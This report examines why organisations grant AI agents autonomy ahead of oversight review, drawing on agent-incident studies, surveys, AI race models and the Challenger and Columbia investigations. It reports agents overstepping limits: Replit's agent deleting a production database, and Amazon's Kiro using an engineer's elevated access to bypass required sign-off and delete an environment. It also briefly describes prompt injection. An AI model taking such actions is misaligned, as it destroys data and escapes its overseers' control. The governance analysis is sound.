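# Why organisations expand AI autonomy before oversight review, and how governance can prevent it

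## What AI autonomy and oversight review are, and how one gets ahead of the other

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to act on behalf of a person or an organisation. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. The agent's autonomy is the set of actions it may take without a person approving them first. An oversight review assesses whether that set can safely grow. It is meant to take place before the set grows, and the reviewer can refuse the expansion and does not gain from approving it. Organisations often widen an agent's autonomy first and hold the review afterwards, or never. Accident investigators in spaceflight and aviation described similar sequences long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence on why they happen comes from those fields.

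### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Developers can give a weak agent a great deal of autonomy, or require a very capable one to consult its user before every step. The oil company ExxonMobil, for example, runs an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate the agent as able to do the whole job from a stated goal, but the company requires a human supervisor to approve the consequential repairs because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data that depends on the same source. Another ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers get through some 20,000 field reports a year, is only allowed to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong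 choice of equipment once it is down the well.

Because autonomy is a set of actions, it can grow in several directions at once. Most obviously, an agent gains autonomy when it gets new tools, as when someone gives a command line to an agent that could only read logs. It also gains autonomy when it may spend more money or read more sensitive data. Feng and colleagues classify tools under "agency" and use "autonomy" for how long the agent runs without its user, but both matter when judging whether review has kept up.

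How far people can reverse an action matters at least as much. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and several universities, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) define an agent's permissions by explicitly listing the kinds of action it may and may not take. They sort actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard each is to undo. Reading a record changes nothing. Opening a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews before merging it, is reversible, while merging it is only partly so. Releasing a bank transfer is irreversible. They class changing access permissions or deploying software to live systems, near the far end of the twelve classes, as both irreversible and "risk-amplifying". Based on action class alone, they rate an agent that reads records entirely by itself as a lower risk than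 an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, although sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between the points where that person is involved. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly declared its love for a journalist in 2023, the journalist could close the window. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, and the founder found out only after the data was gone. The organisation that deploys an agent decides how much it does between those points, so the same model doing the same task can fail much more seriously in one company than in another.

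The number of copies is the dimension people most easily forget. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one shared platform. Hsu and colleagues point out that on platforms like this, a mistake such as an over-broad credential template would appear in every agent at once, and assessing each agent separately would miss it.

With so many dimensions, a single number for "how autonomous" an agent is will mislead. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting permissions for each class of action, on the ground that the same agent performs both trivial and consequential ones. A short scale is still useful, provided that people apply it to one class of action at a time:

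1. Propose: the system suggests an action and a person carries it out.
2. Act on approval: the system carries out an action once a person has approved that particular action.
3. Act and ask: the system handles routine cases alone and stops for a person when it is uncertain or meets a condition that someone fixed beforehand.
4. Act and report: the system acts alone within set limits, and people read about it afterwards.

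This condenses the tiers that Hsu and colleagues propose. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts other scales by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Scales of task performance are a poor fit here because upgrading the model would move an agent up the scale even if nobody changed its permissions.

### Oversight review

Two other activities look like oversight review and often stand in for it. One is testing by the team that built the system. This testing is necessary, but the team usually has a launch date and a reason to want a pass, and it tests for the failures it has thought of. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of companies by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Of the companies that evaluate their agents before deployment, 61% said that in the previous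 year at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers saw. This shows that an internal pass is weak evidence that a system will work in use, but the survey had no comparison group of companies with independent reviewers, so it cannot show that outsiders would have caught more.

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three levels of assurance. At the lowest, an institution compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At the next, it tests its own agent in its own environment. At the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests with the same tool and signs the result. Hsu and colleagues think this change of tester is enough to justify a stronger claim, but it does not give the assessor the power to refuse. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose come closer to doing so. A third-party body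 would test the agent, then either certify the maximum level of autonomy at which it may operate or send it back to the developer.

The other stand-in is monitoring after launch. Monitoring finds problems that testing missed, and finding them quickly may be enough if the action can be reversed. It comes too late for a completed payment or a deleted database that had no backup. Monitoring also starts after the permission has been granted, so the people watching the system are deciding whether to revoke it, and it is usually harder to win support for revoking a permission than for refusing one.

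### Autonomy on paper and actual autonomy

An AI system's actual autonomy is how much it does unchecked in practice, which can be well above the level set in policy. For example, a policy may require human approval for every change, but if the approvers don't look at the changes, the agent is acting alone.

Hsu and colleagues place an agent in the tier for acting on approval only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they classify the agent one tier higher, regardless of how the software is configured. They also suggest that organisations test reviewers directly by slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

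Access is the other common source of the difference. In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and bypassed the two-person sign-off that the company required for changes to live systems. As Wang and colleagues recount, the agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. This could happen without anyone carelessly approving a change, because the agent's credentials let it act without the sign-off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes the general case, in which an AI system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, so the human is in practice no longer in the loop.

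### Four routes by which autonomy gets ahead

An AI system's actual autonomy can get ahead of review in four ways. Someone may grant the autonomy before the review has happened, or users may expand it one setting at a time. Reviews may continue without reviewers examining anything. The system may also change after a sound review. A hypothetical company can illustrate all four.

Tarn Logistics runs delivery-scheduling software for supermarkets. Its maintenance agent reads error logs and proposes fixes, such as restarting a service, clearing a full disk or changing a setting. An engineer reads each proposal and carries it out. Company policy requires the risk officer, who works outside the engineering department, to agree before the agent may change live systems (those that customers are using).

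In March two engineers are on leave and a busy holiday weekend is coming. The head of operations lets the agent restart services by itself and books the risk officer's review for three weeks later. By then, the agent has done several hundred restarts without trouble and the night shift has gone from three people to one. The risk officer had expected to decide whether the agent should start doing this work, but must now decide whether to stop it, which would mean hiring. Granting the permission early may well have been harmless, since a restart is easy to recover from, but the risk officer has lost most of the freedom to refuse it.

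The agent still asks permission for everything else, and the engineers can answer "allow once" or "always allow". One engineer is tired of questions about temporary files and chooses "always allow". Another does the same for cache settings, and a third for network timeouts. By June the engineers have made eleven such choices, and the agent can reconfigure most of the live service by itself. Each choice was reasonable, and none was large enough to send to Tarn's risk officer. Dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar shift among real users, with Anthropic finding that experienced users of its coding agent move towards automatic approval, though they also interrupt the agent more often.

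Changes to the customer database are the only actions nobody has switched to "always allow". Through the summer, an engineer receives about sixty requests a day to approve these changes and approves nearly all of them within a few seconds. The risk officer signs a quarterly form about the agent, with the same text as the quarter before. On the scale above, the agent's database work is nominally at "act on approval", but in practice it is at "act and report", and hardly anyone reads the reports. This route is the hardest to see from outside because the paperwork is complete, with a person's name beside every change.

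In October a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, leads the risk officer to review Tarn's agent properly. She spends two weeks on the review, removes some permissions, limits others and approves the result. In November the supplier replaces the underlying model. In December the engineers connect a new tool that can alter the structure of the database. Her approval is still on file, but it covers the agent as it was before these changes.

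The last of these routes can begin in many ways. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, configuration, memory, learned skills and subagents, among others. It adds that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent itself has not changed, for example when a security control fails or when outside conditions move beyond those in which the agent was evaluated. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) frames the question as whether the old authorisation is still valid for the system that is now acting. Feng and colleagues would have the developer renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or surroundings change, such as when it is given a new tool for manipulating a database. They would allow a faster procedure for minor updates. Some such procedure seems necessary, since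 a full review of every new prompt would take up most of the reviewers' time.

The routes need different remedies because they break different parts of the process. A rule against granting new permissions before a review would have stopped the head of operations in March, but it would not have affected the sixty requests a day, because no one granted any permission there. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) holds that an agent should move to a higher stage of autonomy on demonstrated reliability, not assumed readiness. That principle is sensible for planned steps, but at Tarn only the March decision and the October approval were planned.

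### How common the gap is

Good measurements of the gap do not exist, but two surveys from late 2026 give a rough idea. In the larger, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that for each of five categories of AI, between 54% and 59% of respondents said their teams' systems could either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI initiatives need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also thought that their organisation needs to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively.

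Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) covers a report sponsored by Avanade, a technology consultancy that sells AI services. The respondents were managers describing their own teams, so the figures reflect what they believe is running. One of the five categories is robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps and that companies have long chosen to run unattended. The headline percentages also measure only autonomy, so a system that acts without approval would count the same whether it had been through a thorough independent review or none at all.

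In its own, much smaller survey, VentureBeat asked more specifically whether companies let agents change live systems based on automated checks, without human review. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% in August 2026 said their organisations already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

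There are reasons to doubt a swing that large in one month. August had only 140 respondents, 16% of whom deployed no autonomous agents, and each month's group was a separate, self-selected set of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group also contained more people with the final say on AI purchases. Plumb checked those people separately and found a similar fall, from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix does not account for all of it. The survey does not establish a cause, but it is some evidence that companies sometimes move back towards less autonomy, at least in what they intend.

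## How deadlines, output targets and competition push review back

The head of operations at Tarn Logistics put off the risk officer's review because a busy weekend was coming and two engineers were away. This is an example of production pressure, the push from deadlines, targets and competitors to deliver sooner. It can lead a sensible manager to put off a review that the company as a whole would want, because the manager's department bears the losses from a delay but only part of the losses from an accident.

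### The incentive to skip a review

Suppose a company has built an agent to issue refunds without human approval. An independent review would delay the launch by two weeks, at a cost of $400,000, but would cut the chance that the agent causes a $50 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The review therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.5% of $50 million, or $750,000. This is more than the cost of the delay, so the company should wait.

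Now suppose that the team that built the agent makes the decision. The full $400,000 counts against the team's annual target, but the team would bear only a fifth of the loss from an accident, through its budget and bonuses. To the team, the review is worth $150,000, so it ships. In general, a team has an incentive to skip review when:

cost of delay > team's share of the loss × reduction in probability × size of the loss

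With these numbers, the team would have to bear more than 53% of the loss before it gained from waiting. Delay costs roughly $29,000 a day, so the team would also accept a review if it took only five days. A slow review process gives teams more reason to avoid it, however good the reviews are.

The company's calculation can go wrong in the same way if other people bear some of the loss. If an accident would also cost customers $50 million that the company never repays, the review is worth $1.5 million in total but only $750,000 to the company. The probabilities are also guesses, unlike the launch date. A team that believes the review would only cut the risk from 2% to 1.5% will value it at $250,000, even if the team bears the company's whole $50 million loss.

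Skipping a review is sometimes the right decision. If Tarn's agent could cause a loss of at most $100,000 by restarting a service, a review that reduced the risk by the same 1.5 percentage points would be worth only $1,500.

### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

Often nobody makes this calculation. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation can become unsafe through many small adjustments. In its model, work moves within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from economic failure, workers push it away from overload, and both pushes move it towards the safety limit. People are always trying slightly different ways of working, and those that save money or effort tend to last.

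An oversight review takes money and effort, so the pressures to save money and to save effort both work against it. People also don't know exactly where the safety limit is. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that this is why Rasmussen's diagram has a separate line for where people think the limit is.

Backup safeguards can make the drift harder to notice, because someone can skip one safeguard and see no effect while the others still work. How much one person can safely skip therefore depends on what people in other departments have already skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and operations managers had put the crew under time pressure. Each group had separately reduced the ferry's margin of safety, and no single decision-maker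 could easily see how these choices combined.

Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra margin. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only as long as managers keep them going. He thinks a more promising approach is to make the limits explicit and visible, and to let people practise working near them. For an AI agent, this could mean showing operators which actions the agent now takes without approval and which of those a reviewer has assessed.

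His evidence comes mainly from investigations of major accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Schedule and cost pressure also feature in accounts of the *Challenger* launch. Investigators rarely study organisations that drifted just as far without an accident, so the model explains how accidents can develop but cannot predict how often drift leads to one.

### What schedule pressure does to software

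Research on software projects measures the effects of deadlines more directly. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured outcomes and tested them statistically, nine found that time pressure reduced quality and three found the opposite. Two of those three results were not statistically significant, and the third was a correlation that did not control for other differences between projects. Some of the nine results were also statistically weak.

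Seven papers found that time pressure made work faster, two found that it did so only up to a point, and two found that it made work less efficient. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to moderate pressure is useful and that very high pressure brings no further benefit. Some studies also found no harm to quality. In one, projects with expedited schedules did not have significantly more defects than the company's other projects.

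In an experiment on manual testing, each person found fewer defects under time pressure but more per hour. The experimenters estimated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. A short review by several people may therefore be better than a long one by a single person, at least for finding bugs.

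Checking is especially vulnerable to schedule pressure because it comes last. When design and coding overrun, testing gets less time. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, making it the most common answer. A 19-month study of one company found that its decision-making board came to ignore valid objections because speed had become more important than the quality of its decisions. An oversight review also comes just before launch, and its purpose is to raise objections. However, these studies mostly measured programmers and testers, so they are only indirect evidence about independent reviewers who can refuse a launch.

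### Amazon in 2025 and 2026

Amazon released Kiro, its own AI coding agent, in July 2025. In November, Amazon told engineers in a memo that it did not plan to support any more AI coding tools from other suppliers, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report cited in Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*.

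A target for AI use rewards employees for using the tool whether or not anyone has checked the work, much as one company's target of doubling pull requests rewards volume. Amazon employees interviewed for *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) felt under pressure to use AI, though Amazon says it does not mandate this. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that by May 2026 some employees were running unnecessary tasks through an internal agent tool to make their usage look higher.

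Amazon disputes much of the reporting on two sets of outages. The first is the December 2025 Kiro outage in mainland China, which affected a service for tracking cloud costs. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times account, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told the newspaper that this and another recent outage were "small but entirely foreseeable".

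Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

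Even by Amazon's account, Kiro could do more without being checked than the company intended. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The second set of outages came in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction"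 to the most critical changes. According to the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would also need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied the main points. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and described the meeting as a routine weekly review. It also said it had introduced no new approval requirement. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

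The accounts contradict each other about the sign-off rule, and the public evidence does not show which is right. They differ less on the causes. The internal document covered several months, whereas Amazon was describing one week, and a "GenAI-assisted change" could include one that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice. Neither account shows that the usage target caused an outage. The best evidence that Amazon's use of AI outpaced its safeguards is the statement attributed to Treadwell.

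### Races between developers

Delay is riskier when a competitor may launch first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

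Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But each of the *n* teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more hostile ones. It rises with μ, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

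The result depends on what teams know about capability. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2 and with *e* = 1, the value at which a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

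When teams know each other's capability, a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. A leader with a big enough lead can take full precautions and still win. More rivals usually increase the risk of disaster, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ). At μ = 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

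The finding about information depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study races in which luck affects who wins. Rivals who learn that they are close may still cut corners, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. In these races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very decisive. Commercial AI looks more like this kind of race, since several companies can sell competing models at once.

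In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants in a laboratory game chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but added to that player's risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

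The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses but not in the other, and both were exploratory. The results did not support the hypotheses registered in advance, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. Each player bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, so the game did not test what happens when others bear most of the loss.

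*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each gain from getting ahead but bear only part of the danger their speed adds, like the refund team that bears a fifth of the loss. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

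Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so they are illustrations, not estimates. The benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing even if capability research slows. Without that learning, delay could increase the danger by exposing people to risky systems for longer. The comparison between policies is more useful. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all.

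### Shorter testing and clauses about competitors

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a rival's release can lead a developer to cut planned safety evaluations short. The best-known examples come from two press reports about OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to finish testing GPT-4o in one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter testing can be as thorough if automated tests check for the same problems, but automation helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

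Some developers' safety policies also allow them to change their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, reasoning that it would add little to the risk.

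This reasoning can be correct for one company, since withholding a dangerous capability may protect nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, each one's small addition helps justify the next one's. The conditions in OpenAI's clause could limit this, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. Oversight review, as defined here, requires that judgement to be made by someone with nothing to gain from the answer.

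In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan accepts that audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but expects no slowdown, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

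Companies that slow down together could face legal risk. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even if it fails, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful about discussing release dates or minimum testing periods with each other. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the same testing requirement for every developer, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

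## Normalisation of deviance, or how repeated success lowers the standard

Standards can slip even in an organisation that holds every review, not only in one where teams under production pressure skip reviews they know they should hold. People find a departure from a safety standard, study it, decide it is acceptable, and see nothing bad follow. After this happens a few times, they treat the departure as normal and judge the next one against it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

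### How an anomaly becomes the baseline

*Challenger* broke apart because hot gas burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint relied on two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep the gas in. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains how she reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about these joints from an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents.

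She found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers inspecting the recovered boosters found damage to an O-ring, treated it as a sign of possible danger, analysed it, and then classed it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard for how much damage the joint could take. Once a mission had flown safely under that standard, the decision became a precedent for flying with the same damage again. Managers and engineers agreed on these decisions, and the engineers who later opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves written the risk assessments.

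The evidence looked less alarming at the time than it does now. Several flights without booster damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were behaving as expected.

NASA also held a formal, adversarial review before every launch, in four tiers. At the lowest tier, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety inspectors were independent, but they came rarely and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the division of work hid the danger without anyone intending to conceal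 it. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval may still approve a bad decision if the project team supplies all the evidence.

### The O-rings, flight by flight

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published the inspection results for every flight. The original standard was no damage at all, since neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. These were the main turning points:

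| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and accepted that some would occur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings at 53°F (12°C), and heat on a backup ring | Flew again in April |
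| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary seal had failed and gas had eroded the backup | Imposed a "launch constraint" in July, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Erosion in two joints and gas past the primary ring in a third | Launched *Challenger* 16 days after this flight |

Heat, erosion or escaping gas affected the seals on two of the first nine flights and on 12 of the next 15. Part of the increase probably came from a safety check in which technicians pumped air between the two O-rings before launch to test for leaks. NASA raised the test pressure around the start of 1984, and engineers at NASA and Thiokol concluded that the air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas.

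The limit of 0.090 inches came from a calculation of how far a jet of gas could eat into a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. This left a margin of 0.005 inches on a part that was not supposed to erode at all. NASA had formally stopped counting on the backup ring in December 1982, because the joint could bend open under pressure, but managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

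### Having to prove the launch unsafe

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning would be far colder than at any previous launch. In a conference call that evening, they recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

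Thiokol's managers took a break to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, and they could not. He and Boisjoly both said that the contractor normally had to show it was ready to fly.

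The burden of proof changed that evening, so that engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe rather than NASA requiring proof that it was safe. Nobody had flight data for *Challenger*'s joints at 31°F, the temperature at which they would operate, so the engineers could not prove the danger and the launch went ahead. The same lack of data would have stopped the launch if NASA had demanded proof of safety.

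The flight record contained better evidence than the two flights they argued about. The joints between booster segments, one of which failed on *Challenger*, had shown damage or signs of heat on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Hindsight makes it easier to choose 65°F as the dividing line, but anyone who had also looked at the undamaged flights could have seen that cold mattered.

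### Foam strikes and the loss of *Columbia*

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same pattern in the agency's decisions about foam. Debris had hit earlier shuttles, and every safe return strengthened the belief that it did not threaten the flight. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam about as big as the one that had hit *Columbia* and discounted it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

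The previous flights also affected what managers did while the crew was still in orbit. Cameras had recorded the strike, and worried engineers asked for high-resolution satellite images of the damage. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that managers turned them down. They had concluded, without adequate data, that the strike was a "turnaround" issue, meaning technicians could repair the heat-shielding tiles after landing.

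*Columbia* is good evidence that the pattern can return after an organisation has tried to correct it. After *Challenger*, NASA had tightened its launch rules, begun recording all anomalies and brought astronauts into the final review. *Columbia* is weaker evidence that the pattern is general, because both accidents happened in one agency. The second diagnosis was also not independent of the first, since Vaughan worked on the staff of the *Columbia* investigation, which used her *Challenger* research for its comparison.

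### Deliberate rule-breaking and practical drift

In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan discovered that three of the most controversial apparent violations had complied with NASA's rules. She had expected to find misconduct, because the Commission's report described managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. But the waivers of the launch constraint, for instance, were signed after an extra engineering review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished one member of the Commission, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA's procedure required it.

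Vaughan's account may play down the dissent. She correctly notes that a 1977 memo called only the option of "no change" to the joint unacceptable, but a 1979 memo signed by a NASA branch chief called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable". Boisjoly complained that she made the engineers "sound like puppets". She and the Commission still agree on the central point, that NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they would accept as the damage grew.

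The right remedy depends on whether people broke the rules for gain. Making the refund team in the earlier example liable for more of the loss could change its decision. Liability does much less when everyone believes the risk is small. A compliance audit would not have helped much at NASA either, because the auditors would have found a signed waiver for each flight.

Scott Snook described a different process, practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Units had gradually adapted the written procedures to suit their own work, while each assumed that the others still followed the originals. Practice moved away from a written standard that stayed the same, whereas at NASA the written standard itself changed.

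Practical drift and normalisation of deviance can both happen with an AI agent. When Tarn's engineers clicked "always allow" eleven times, practice drifted away from a policy that nobody had changed. It would have been normalisation of deviance if the risk officer had instead raised the number of failed database changes she would accept each month because last month's failures had done no harm. An auditor can find practical drift by comparing the agent's logs with the current policy, but to find normalisation, the auditor has to compare the current policy with older versions and ask what justified each change.

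### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can isolate the effect of a lucky outcome in a way that accident histories cannot. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave participants an account of an unmanned space mission whose manager had made questionable decisions, and varied the ending. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when it had succeeded without luck, and lower when it had failed. In another exercise, participants who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to keep driving a Mars rover despite a risk of bad weather.

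These results support one step in Vaughan's sequence, in which people interpret a narrow escape as a success and then take more risk. Participants made brief decisions alone about imaginary missions, so the results cannot show that trained engineers do the same over several years, with colleagues checking their work.

### The argument applied to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay, quoted by Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies increasingly let agents take consequential actions based on output that nobody should trust. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies then relax or drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" He thinks they mistake the absence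 of a successful attack for security.

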